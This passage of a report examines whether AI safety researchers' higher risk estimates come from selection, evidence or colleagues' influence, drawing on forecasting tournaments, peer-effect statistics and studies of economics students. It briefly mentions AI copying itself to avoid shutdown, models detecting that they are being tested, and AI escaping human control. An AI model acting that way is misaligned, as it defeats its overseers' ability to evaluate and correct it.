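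However, the institute had picked people who were unlikely to change their minds. It recruited sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They had already heard months of argument, and anyone who finished the tournament worried would not have qualified as a sceptic. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the worried participants as people who could present their side well. The result is weak evidence of how a researcher with no firm opinion would respond.

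Changes in such small probabilities are also hard to interpret. A reader of the institute's announcement noticed that, in a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities. Still, a move from 0.10% to 0.12% is best read as no change.

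Scholars in other fields don't often convert each other this way either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely abandoned their original theory. Disagreements about AI may therefore persist for reasons that have little to do with AI.

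### What kept the two sides apart

Both groups thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried participants at 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humanity as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and the median worried participant expected it in 2045.

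The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put a 30% chance, and the worried participants 40%, on at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Many of the disagreements were therefore about the speed of change. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

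The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. They could expect the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

People's general assumptions about how fast the world changes probably come from their education, temperament and earlier career, so these assumptions are more likely to affect which field people enter than to result from joining it. The same may be true of personality. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues note that the sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines. Some early readers suspected that the worried group was more open to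 new experiences, though nobody tested this. If openness makes people more willing both to accept a long chain of reasoning and to take an unusual job, people in the profession could be more worried than others without any influence from colleagues.

The sceptics typically gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but said they would change their estimates if real systems showed the dangerous behaviour that the theory predicted. By that account, they spent the eight weeks considering mostly the kind of argument they found least persuasive.

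### Who had been right about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Across all subjects, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field, but on AI the experts did better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' forecasts on four tests of AI ability, including whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

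All four results depended heavily on how fast language models would improve, so someone who was right about that would tend to do well on every test. The combined evidence for the experts' view of AI progress is therefore closer to the ratio between the groups' probabilities for a single result, which ranged from about 2 to 1 to about 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be the right figure only if the results were independent.

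The experts may have been right because they knew more about AI, or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field and progress happened to be rapid. The tournament's questions on climate technology give the second explanation some support. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

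Two fields are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is what AI Impacts would predict if optimists are drawn to work on the technologies they believe in. It also means the experts' success with AI doesn't show that learning about it made them optimistic.

Forecasting progress accurately has not resolved the argument about danger either. Across the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk. One possible reason is that the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected powerful AI this century, so learning that it was arriving sooner would not by itself give them a reason to expect extinction.

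### How much can small shifts explain?

The small shifts could mean that people's existing beliefs account for most of the difference between AI safety researchers and everyone else, which would make selection into the field the main cause. They could also mean that an evening, or even eight weeks, is too short to reproduce the effect of years in a field.

A rise of 6.4 points is not small if it lasts. In the invented example at the start of this report, several years in the field had an effect of only 5 points. If half of the Harvard rise lasted, and a researcher had one such experience every year, ten years would add 32 points, more than enough to explain the 20-point gap between the medians of safety leaders and AI authors.

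Short exposures to arguments can have lasting effects on beliefs about other subjects. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites experiments in which talking with an AI that answered people's own reasons with evidence durably reduced their belief in conspiracy theories. The conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. But existing facts can refute many conspiracy theories, while no fact yet available settles whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so a tailored conversation about AI risk might have a weaker or less lasting effect.

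The available evidence also suggests that arguments have less effect on people who have already heard many of them. At Harvard, the rise was smaller among people who had already heard more. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their minds. If arguments have most of their effect early, ten years of hearing them would add far less than ten times the effect of one evening.

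Both results could be explained by some people being easier to persuade than others. The newcomers at Harvard had chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone, while the institute's sceptics had already been through a tournament without being convinced. Among the 15 attendees who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates, by about 20 points on average, and six did not change theirs. If only those nine went on to work in AI safety, a survey that followed them would greatly overstate the talk's effect on other people.

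How worried people are beforehand seems to be a poor predictor of how persuadable they are. At Harvard, people's first estimates did not predict who would change their answer. In Gates's interviews, neither researchers' timelines nor their sympathy for the arguments reliably predicted whether they would report a lasting effect. This counts against the simplest version of the selection theory, in which people join AI safety with a high estimate and keep it, but people who are easier to persuade could still be more likely to join.

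Random assignment would remove some of the uncertainty. Gates and the Harvard researchers had no comparison group, and the institute's projects had no group of similar people who did not take part. Severin Field's test with short texts included a comparison text but had too few participants. The Harvard results imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 13 points. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 70 people who heard the arguments and 70 who heard something else to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6.4-point difference. The experiment could recruit AI researchers without mentioning risk in the invitation, as the AI Impacts survey did.

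Even a perfect experiment with arguments would leave out much of what a researcher learns at work. Safety researchers run their own tests on AI systems, and some have seen models that the public has not. ChatGPT worried Yoshua Bengio far more than Stuart Russell's book had. The institute's sceptics said that they too would respond more to a demonstration than to a theory. Asking the same 11 people again after such a demonstration would show whether they had predicted their own responses correctly.

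## Telling evidence from the influence of colleagues

Most of the arguments researchers hear come from colleagues, as does much of the approval they want, often in the same conversation. A researcher who hears about a worrying experiment over lunch also sees how worried everyone else at the table is. This makes it harder to separate learning from socialization than to separate either from selection.

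Statisticians and economists have mostly worked on the easier question of whether members of a group change each other's behaviour at all. Even that is often impossible to answer just by observing the group.

### The reflection problem

Members of a group tend to behave alike. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares explaining this to interpreting the movements of a person and their mirror image. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell, however long they watched, whether the image moved the person, the person moved the image or something else moved both. Manski calls this the reflection problem. It arises in groups because the average opinion may influence members' opinions but is also made up of them.

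Suppose an analyst surveys dozens of offices and plots each researcher's risk estimate against the average for their office. People in an office that averages 40% give 40% on average, and people in an office that averages 10% give 10%, so the line through the points has a slope of exactly one. This is not evidence that colleagues influence each other, because the average is calculated from those same estimates and the slope would be one even if nobody had ever spoken to a colleague. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, proves a general version of this. If the analyst knows nothing about people except which group they belong to, a model in which they simply mirror their group fits any data, so the analyst cannot use the data to refute it.

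Knowing what else affects people's opinions sometimes helps. Suppose everyone in one office has used an unreleased model, and their estimates average 20 points higher than those in an otherwise similar office without access. Using the model may have added 20 points to each person's estimate. Or it may have added only 10, after which each person also added half of any rise in the office's average. The total rise, *r*, would then satisfy

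*r = 10 + 0.5r*

which gives 20 points again. A survey of the two offices cannot tell these explanations apart, but it could if only half of the first office had access:

| Explanation (invented numbers) | Rise among staff with access | Rise among staff without access | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model adds 20 points and colleagues add nothing | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| The model adds 10 points and colleagues add half the average rise | 15 | 5 | 10 |

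The people without access let us distinguish the effect of evidence from the influence of colleagues. If half of *every* office had access, we could no longer do so, because we could not observe what people say when neither they nor their colleagues have used the model. Manski shows more generally that influence can be measured in a statistical model of this kind only if the outside cause and group membership are moderately related. The calculation also assumes that the offices are otherwise alike.

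Even then, the 5-point rise among staff without access need not be socialization. Their colleagues may have told them what the model did, which would be learning. Economists who measure "peer effects" usually count both learning from peers and socialization.

### Friends who were already alike

People also choose whom they spend time with. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from the question parents ask: "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey's example inspired him. Or they may have become friends because they both love roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills makes them both jump off bridges. Or the bridge may be collapsing, so that jumping is safer than staying.

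The taste for thrills is the most troublesome possibility because nobody has measured it. In AI, the equivalent might be a willingness to follow an abstract argument to an alarming conclusion. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, become friends partly because they share this trait, and it makes each likely to become worried about AI eventually.

- If Ana was worried last year, she probably has the trait.
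- If Ben is her friend, he probably has it too.
- If Ben has it, he is more likely than other people to be worried this year.

Ana's opinion last year therefore predicts Ben's opinion this year, even if they have never discussed AI. An analyst who knew about the friendship and had both people's earlier answers would still see what looks like Ana influencing Ben. Shalizi and Thomas prove that, in general, no amount of observation can separate the two explanations. Separating them requires either measuring the hidden trait or making strong assumptions about how opinions and friendships form.

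One proposed way to separate influence from shared traits uses one-sided friendships. If Ben names Ana as a friend but she does not name him, influence should run mainly from her to him, whereas a shared trait should make each equally good at predicting the other. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on 400 simulated people who had a hidden trait and no influence on each other. The two directions should have differed only by chance, each coming out ahead about half the time, but the same direction came out ahead in about 77% of 5,000 runs.

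Influence from colleagues can also look like the effect of someone's background. In another simulation, people began with opinions chosen by coin flip and then repeatedly copied a random friend. People with the same background were more likely to be friends. After a few hundred steps, background predicted opinion, although it had no effect on anyone's opinion, and later in the same run the association reversed. So if a survey found that physicists in AI safety were more worried than economists there, the physicists might have copied the worry from each other after they arrived rather than brought it with them from physics.

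Shalizi and Thomas describe a partial remedy: find a third person who is just as similar to Ben as his colleagues are but could not have influenced him. In AI, this could be someone who accepted a job in Ben's office but never started. If Ben's opinions come to resemble his colleagues' more than this person's, the extra resemblance probably comes from working together. It could still come from arguments, a wish to fit in, or evidence that only the office has.

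### Models of friendship and opinion

The most ambitious attempt to separate influence from choice of friends models both at once. Steglich, Snijders and Pearson, in *Dynamic Networks and Behavior*, developed a method for groups in which everyone has reported their friends and their behaviour on at least two occasions. Its main steps are as follows:

- Between surveys, at random moments, one person gets a chance to add or drop a single friendship, or to move one step up or down on the scale of behaviour. The person may also change nothing.
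- Each option has a score. It can include credit for returning someone's friendship, befriending a friend's friend, choosing a friend who behaves similarly, or behaving more like one's existing friends.
- The probability of an option is *e* raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the options. Higher-scoring options are therefore more likely but never certain.
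- A computer simulates many possible histories and adjusts the weights in the score until the histories resemble the later surveys.

The weight on choosing similar friends measures selection, and the weight on becoming more like existing friends measures influence. Modelling the time between surveys matters because two people can change and change back before the next survey. Steglich and colleagues estimated that such changes added 7–10% to the changes their surveys recorded.

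They applied the method to friendship, smoking and drinking among pupils at a Scottish school, surveyed three times between 1995 and 1997. Pupils became more like their friends in both habits, and the evidence was stronger for drinking. A simple version of the model also gave evidence that pupils chose friends with similar habits, but this evidence weakened once the model allowed for other reasons for friendship, such as having friends in common or being the same sex. For smoking, two standard measures of similarity gave different results on whether selection or influence had contributed more.

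A study of AI researchers could use the same method to track risk estimates instead of smoking. Public co-authorship records would show roughly who works with whom, but the study would also need dated opinions from nearly everyone in the group, including people who rarely publish.

It would also rely on the method's assumptions, most importantly that the chance of each change depends only on the current friendships, the current behaviour and the background characteristics in the data. Suppose Ana and Ben become friends because both are willing to follow abstract arguments, a trait the data don't measure, and a year later that trait makes them both worried. The model would attribute their worry to influence. If they became worried first and friends afterwards, it would attribute their friendship to selection on worry. Steglich and colleagues acknowledge that a study without an experiment can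 never rule out such errors. The model would also count it as influence whether Ana changed Ben's mind with an excellent argument or he changed it to please her.

### Two offices

Under random assignment, newcomers don't choose their colleagues. Suppose newcomers who put extinction-level risk at 20% are assigned by lottery to one of two offices. Before they arrive, the average estimate is 40% in the first office and 10% in the second.

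| What changes newcomers' minds (invented numbers) | Later average, 40% office | Later average, 10% office | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available to both offices | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Moving 60% of the way to the office's average | 32% | 14% | 18 |
| Evidence raises everyone to 25%, then they move 40% of the way to the office's average | 31% | 19% | 12 |

Before the newcomers arrived, the gap between the offices was 30 points. Dividing the gap between the two groups of newcomers by 30 gives the strength of the office's influence, which is 18 ÷ 30 = 60% in the second row and 12 ÷ 30 = 40% in the third. Evidence that moves everyone equally doesn't change the gap. Measuring the offices before the newcomers arrive avoids the reflection problem, because the newcomers' answers are not yet part of the averages.

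AI researchers are seldom assigned to offices at random, and someone whose estimate is already 35% may well prefer the first office. Comparing newcomers who started from the same estimate would help, but they could still differ in how easily they are persuaded.

A lottery would not solve a further problem, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding. People who share a social tie also tend to share surroundings that affect them both. The first office may have an unreleased model that hides its reasoning, while the second works with public models. Newcomers to the first office might then reach 32% because of what they saw, even if their colleagues had no influence on them. This is a realistic possibility, since Jacob Coxon described models that detected that they were being tested as a daily fact of his work at Anthropic.

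Several comparisons could help separate the effect of evidence from the influence of colleagues. If only some newcomers in the first office can use the unreleased model, the others' views show how working at the company affects people without direct access. If the model later becomes public, people in the second office can examine it too, and the gap should shrink if it came from the evidence. A newcomer who leaves the first office will remember the model but will no longer need the approval of colleagues there, so a return towards 20% would suggest socialization. But some leavers stay friends with their old colleagues, and others leave because they had already stopped agreeing with them.

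The newcomers' opinions on unrelated subjects would also be informative. Suppose people in the first office are unusually confident that fusion power will arrive soon. Using an unreleased chatbot gives newcomers little reason to agree, so if they become more confident about fusion too, their colleagues are probably influencing them.

### Shared mistakes

Checking forecasts against outcomes is another way to detect learning, because someone who learns about AI should get better at predicting it. But a newcomer who blindly copied accurate colleagues would improve too, so improvement alone doesn't show learning.

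Shared mistakes are better evidence of influence than shared correct answers. Teachers who suspect two pupils of cheating look for identical wrong answers, since two pupils can easily get the same right answer on their own. Suppose newcomers to two offices give AI a 50% chance of passing a certain test by the end of the year. Their colleagues in the first office say 80%, those in the second say 30%, and AI passes. If newcomers in both offices had moved to 70%, they were probably learning from something other than their colleagues' opinions. If those in the second office had dropped to 38%, they had followed their colleagues toward the wrong answer. One question proves little, because the second office may have had good but misleading evidence. A convincing test would need dozens of questions on different subjects.

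This test works better for timelines than for extinction, because nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-run risk, so a newcomer who gets better at predicting benchmarks may still have taken their estimate of extinction risk from colleagues.

### Private answers

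People who say one thing to colleagues and another in an anonymous survey are probably adjusting at least one answer to its audience. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes this pressure at meetings about AGI risk. People who raised doubts apologized for sounding like sceptics and insisted that they weren't, and the apology seemed to make others take them more seriously. Salvaggio is a sceptic who compares such a conference to a service for someone else's faith, so someone who believes in AGI risk might remember the same meetings differently. But Ada, the Finnish data scientist, noticed something similar in herself when she raised fewer objections during her AI safety course.

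Social pressure can also discourage people from expressing worry about AI. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) report in *Views on AI aren't binary* that people worried about uncontrollable AI complain of being punished socially and professionally for raising the subject. An AI researcher in a sceptical department may therefore hide worry for the same reason that a safety researcher hides doubt.

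People in a team of ten may not answer even an anonymous survey candidly, because colleagues could guess who wrote what. A list experiment protects them better. Half of a large group see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction". If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.5, about 40% agree with the extra statement, and no individual has revealed a view. If only 15% of the group say the same thing openly, many are keeping their view to themselves. The method needs hundreds of people, because the answers to the harmless statements add a lot of noise.

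If people answer differently in private than in public, they are watching what they say. Matching answers don't rule out socialization, because people can come to sincerely hold an opinion they first expressed to fit in.

### Arguments and trusted people

Another clue is whether people can explain their opinions or can only name the person they got them from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post, asks people who lack the time to form their own view to say whose they are using, instead of giving only an estimate such as "median 2040". Its sample statements include one from someone who put their own numbers into a forecasting model after half an hour's thought, and one from someone who defers to Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question the most. Cotra wrote an influential report that estimates how much computing power human-level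 AI might need.

The post also invited readers to take a survey on the subject. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The results came out in 2023. The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondents themselves, each at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, came next.

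In the survey, deferring to oneself meant relying on one's own impression of the evidence. The survey may overstate how many people did this, because forum users like to be seen as thinking for themselves. One reader said that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced even the opinions that felt like their own. This reader would have given those forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time. People who defer to Christiano or Karnofsky may also be getting part of Cotra's view indirectly. The organizers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one analysis because their views may depend on similar assumptions.

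The survey therefore shows that many people in this community were relying on a few forecasters, but it didn't measure how much weight they gave each one. Anyone who saw the invitation could answer. The survey was also about timelines, and people may defer more or less when they estimate extinction-level risk.

People readily find reasons for opinions they acquired in other ways, so being able to state an argument does not prove that it changed someone's mind. A better test is what changes the opinion later. Suppose a trusted forecaster moves a forecast from 2050 to 2040 without explaining why. People who rely on the forecaster should change their own forecasts at once, while people who rely on the argument should wait for a reason. If someone then finds an error in the argument, the people who rely on it should react more.

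### A small world

Deference is riskier in a community whose members mostly listen to each other. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the journalist Celia Ford argues that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world of their own, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how ideas spread in that world through career advice, online forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A related talk announced by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, describes a culture that fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge. A newcomer can encounter the same forecast as evidence, as career advice and as a sign of what good people care about.

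Several readers commented on Transformer that Ford's criticism was out of date. They pointed out that BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, advertises on LinkedIn to find people from outside, and that most researchers on the MATS training programme publish at mainstream conferences. Companies, governments, charities and universities now all do safety research. But one reader who runs a safety programme agreed with Ford, saying that the community spends too little time checking its assumptions.

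Co-authorship gives a more objective measure of separation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Here, AI ethics covers harms such as biased decisions and unfair treatment, while AI safety covers both technical reliability and extinction. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links stayed within one field, compared with about half if the same authors had teamed up at random. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

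The two camps are well separated, but Roytburg and Miller also classed 51% of those authors as mixed because their papers used keywords from both fields. The 83.1% fits the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) only if the calculation leaves out the mixed authors or assigns each to a side.

The two fields also overlap more in subject matter than in authorship. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The wording of their abstracts has also become more similar over time, although AI writing tools may explain some of that.

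People in both fields can therefore study similar systems and reach different conclusions about catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues think one of the deepest disagreements is over whether AI could escape human control, a risk that the ethics community tends to consider negligible or impossible in the foreseeable future. Each group mostly writes with its own members, which could suggest that colleagues influence these views. But the groups also draw on different disciplines, with ethics researchers more likely to come from work on fairness and the social study of technology. They may have disagreed before they met their present colleagues, and a shared interest is an ordinary reason to write a paper together.

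The authors who connect the fields could provide better evidence. If they held intermediate views before their first joint paper, those views probably led them to collaborate, but if their views moved afterwards, the collaboration may have been the cause.

### Money

Colleagues and employers can reward opinions with jobs, grants and shares as well as approval. Different financial incentives favor different opinions. A researcher whose grant depends on AI being dangerous has a reason to conclude that it is, while someone who owns shares in an AI company has a reason to expect powerful AI soon and to believe that building it is acceptable.

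According to Bristow and colleagues, critics in AI ethics argue that talk of extinction distracts regulators from present harms and helps AI companies recruit. One of Transformer's readers made a different criticism, accusing researchers who moved to Anthropic of promoting interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, as a solution to a problem they were making worse. If that is right, a financial stake might make researchers think a solution is closer than it is without changing their view of the danger. A survey that asked only for the probability of extinction could miss this, because someone may give a high estimate and still be too confident in their own company's plan.

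Another reader described a subtler pressure from funders, who prefer projects that fit their own idea of what will help. Researchers without savings need a funder. This reader's solution was to have several sources of income, including work unrelated to the research.

Comparing employees who joined the same company a few months apart would help show how much money matters, because they become free to sell their shares at different times. If their estimates consistently changed after they sold, whatever the news at the time, the shares had probably been affecting their judgment. Comparing rich shareholders with everyone else would not show this, because people who believe in AI are more likely to join AI companies and keep their shares. Even the comparison of employees could mislead if worry led some of them to sell sooner, just as it led Coxon to give up his Anthropic shares.

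### When following colleagues makes sense

It can be rational to adopt a colleague's opinion without hearing the argument. Nobody has time to check everything, and a person who has spent five years on a question probably knows more about it than a newcomer. Manski's 1991 paper cites work by the economist John Conlisk showing that imitating better-informed people can be the best policy when thinking for oneself takes a lot of effort. It also cites models in which groups punish members who deviate, so a newcomer might copy colleagues either because they know more or to avoid punishment.

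A colleague's opinion is evidence if the colleague would probably have believed something else had the facts been different. Bayes' rule gives the weight it should have. Suppose a newcomer puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and has five worried colleagues, each of whom would be twice as likely to worry if catastrophe were coming as if it weren't.

- If all five reached their views independently, their worry multiplies the odds by 2 five times, or by 32. The newcomer should move to odds of 8 to 1, or 89%.
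- If one of them worked it out and the other four copied, their worry multiplies the odds by 2 only once. The newcomer should move to odds of 1 to 2, or 33%.

If four people in an office have copied a fifth person's worry, a newcomer who doesn't know this can easily count one judgment as five. If the newcomer then becomes worried too, the next one sees six worried people. Everyone might be reasoning sensibly from what they know, and the office could still become very confident because of one person's mistake. The four copied opinions give an outsider no additional evidence, whether people copied out of respect for an expert or fear of looking foolish.

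An experiment can still test the newcomers' own motive. Someone who uses other people's opinions as evidence should care about well-informed people everywhere, not just those nearby. In the example of the offices that average 40% and 10%, an experimenter could tell all the newcomers both figures and show them that the two offices have the same evidence and equally good forecasting records. The offices together average 25%, so newcomers who still move 60% of the way towards informed opinion should go from 20% to 23%, whichever office they joined. If they end at 32% and 14% instead, they are giving their own colleagues' opinions more weight than the information in them justifies.

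## How other professions have been studied

Economists have argued since the early 1980s about whether their subject makes people selfish. The simplest models in economics textbooks assume that people care only about their own interests. Students might absorb that attitude from the theory, or selfish people might be more drawn to the subject. Researchers have tried several study designs, and their conclusions changed as the designs improved. There are fewer studies of philosophers of religion and American federal judges, but these studies address problems that the work on economists leaves open.

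### Games and honesty questions

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play the prisoner's dilemma for real money. Two players each chose to cooperate or defect. Each earned $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $3 and the other earned nothing. A player therefore earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

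Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices, compared with 38.8% for other students. Men defected more often than women, and economics students are more likely to be male, but a gap of about 17 percentage points remained after adjusting for sex, year of study and the rules of the game. When players could promise each other beforehand to cooperate, economics majors defected 29% of the time and other students 26%.

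These figures don't show when the difference arose. Frank and colleagues looked for an effect of training by comparing younger and older students in the games without promises.

| Defection rate | First two years of college | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% |
| Gap (points) | 20.0 | 29.8 |

The gap is about ten points wider among the older students. Economics courses could have kept students from becoming more cooperative as they matured, as other students seem to. But the younger and older students were different people, so the table would look the same if nobody had changed and cooperative students tended to drop economics for another major. Two-thirds of the gap was already present in the first two years, when students had taken few economics courses.

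Frank and colleagues also questioned the same students in September and December, in two introductory economics classes and an astronomy class at Cornell. The questions described two dilemmas. In one, a business owner receives ten computers and a bill for nine. In the other, someone finds an envelope containing $100 and the owner's address. Students estimated how likely other people, and they themselves, were to be honest. More students moved towards dishonest answers in the economics classes than in the astronomy class, and the shift was largest in the class whose instructor had emphasized the prisoner's dilemma.

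That design is better because the two economics classes began with nearly the same average answers and the astronomy class shows how answers change over a semester at Cornell without economics. The measure is weaker, because the published comparison counts only the students whose answers became less honest. A class whose answers varied more would therefore look as if it had become more cynical. Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) also points out that a course might make people more willing to admit selfish motives without changing what they do. Frank and colleagues called their evidence of a causal effect "clearly less compelling" than their evidence of a difference.

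Critics replied with evidence about behaviour. In *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996), Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen granted that economics students seemed less cooperative in what they said and how they played games. They then left envelopes of money in classrooms, much as in the second dilemma, and more were returned from the economics classes, but the experiment could not show who had picked them up. In *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?* (1996), Frank and colleagues accepted that the evidence from outside the laboratory was ambiguous, but thought the burden of proof still lay with their critics. Carter and Irons had already used a different game to reach the opposite conclusion in 1991, that economists are "already different when they begin their study of economics", as quoted in Stand-Up Economist's literature review, *Are Economists Selfish?*

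### Zurich's registration form

*Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) is a much larger study, based on data that the University of Zurich had not collected for research. Every semester, the letter that students used to renew their registration asked whether they wanted to give 7 Swiss francs to a fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. The data cover 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters from 1998 to 2001, including each new student's first decision, which came before the first lecture.

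Over the whole period, economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students. Splitting the figures by stage of study makes it look as if economics courses caused much of the difference.

| Stage of study | Economics students who gave | Other students who gave | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First semester | 68% | 73% | 5 |
| Basic stage (about two years, including the first semester) | 67% | 71% | 4 |
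| Main stage | 56% | 70% | 14 |
| Doctorate | 61% | 61% | Less than 1 |

A gap of 5 points before the first lecture must come from selection or earlier learning. The jump from 4 points to 14 looks like the effect of two years of economic theory. After adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics, Frey and Meier found that entering the main stage was associated with an additional fall of 6.9 points for economics students. But the doctoral students had studied the most theory and gave as often as anyone else, which doesn't fit this explanation.

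Students had to pass an exam to enter the main stage, and many failed. Those who passed chose between economics proper and business. Frey and Meier could look up how some of them had behaved in the basic stage. Future business students had given 61% of the time and future economists 73%. Business students made more than six times as many main-stage decisions as economists, so students who reached the main stage had probably given about 63% of the time in the basic stage, compared with 67% for everyone in that stage. The less generous students were more likely to continue, which lowered the average without changing anyone's behaviour.

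To remove such differences entirely, Frey and Meier compared each student only with the same student in other semesters. This comparison could use only students who gave in some semesters and not in others, which left 7,129. Among them, the fall in giving on entering the main stage, which had suggested indoctrination, disappeared, and the estimate showed a slight rise instead. That estimate isn't very precise, since it is compatible with anything from a 28% fall in a student's odds of giving to a 76% rise. Additional semesters of economics also had no detectable effect.

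One result from the same analysis fits that conclusion less well. Setting aside a slow decline over time, the odds of giving among students in other fields were about 50% higher in the rest of the basic stage than in their first semester. Economics students' odds hardly changed. Frey and Meier don't count this as harm done by economics, because economics students did not become less generous. But the effect of a field also depends on how students outside it change, and economics students fell behind them. In the games, too, other students became more cooperative while economics majors stayed the same.

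It is unclear whether the courses caused this difference. It appeared early and did not noticeably grow in later semesters, although a theory's influence should grow as students learn more of it. New students also make their first decision before meeting any classmates. Perhaps meeting classmates makes most students more generous but has less effect on those who choose economics.

In the Zurich records, the result also depends heavily on the comparison group. Relative to arts students, business students' giving fell by 7.5 points when they entered the main stage of their studies, but veterinary students' giving fell by 8.0 points, and nobody suspects veterinary courses of teaching selfishness. Comparing business students with veterinary students would therefore have shown no sign of indoctrination. The result also depends on who counts as an economist. Future business students accounted for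 almost all of the selection, although students of economics proper learned far more of the theory that was supposed to make them selfish.

The answer is credible mainly because the university questioned all students, whatever their subject, before the first lecture and every semester afterwards, and also recorded payments. When Frey and Meier surveyed the same student population anonymously, 18% replied, and 73% of the usable replies came from people who said they gave, compared with an actual rate of 68%. AI research has no comparable record, since even LEAP began with people already in their fields.

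### Courses that changed the students who didn't major

Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, repeated the Zurich study at the University of Washington, using records of the economics courses each student had taken. When students registered for classes each quarter, they were asked online whether they wanted to give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to a group that lobbied for affordable tuition. About 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG in a given quarter, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors, according to Bauman's summary, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *On Schools Function*. For the tuition group, the figures were 10% and almost 15%.

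Economics majors were less generous because of selection, and their courses had no detectable effect on them. But students majoring in other subjects became less likely to give after taking economics courses. Studying only one of these groups would therefore have given the wrong idea of how economics teaching affects the other.

Majors may have arrived already thinking the way the courses encourage, which left less for the courses to change. They also gave so rarely that their rate could not fall far. Whatever the reason, the effect of a field's ideas on people who join it may be a poor guide to their effect on people who don't, because joiners are not always easier to influence.

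The donations are an imperfect measure of selfishness. The economist Steven Landsburg objected that a student might refuse to support lower tuition out of concern for taxpayers. Bauman concedes in the Stand-Up Economist review that this is possible but finds it implausible given the earlier experiments. The objection is stronger for the non-majors than he allows, because a course could reduce their donations by persuading them that tuition subsidies are wasteful, without making them less generous. The objection applies less to Zurich's funds because they helped students directly.

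Applying this design to AI would require data on what people outside the field had studied, and on their opinions before and after. The surveys of AI authors provide neither.

### One semester, with real money at stake

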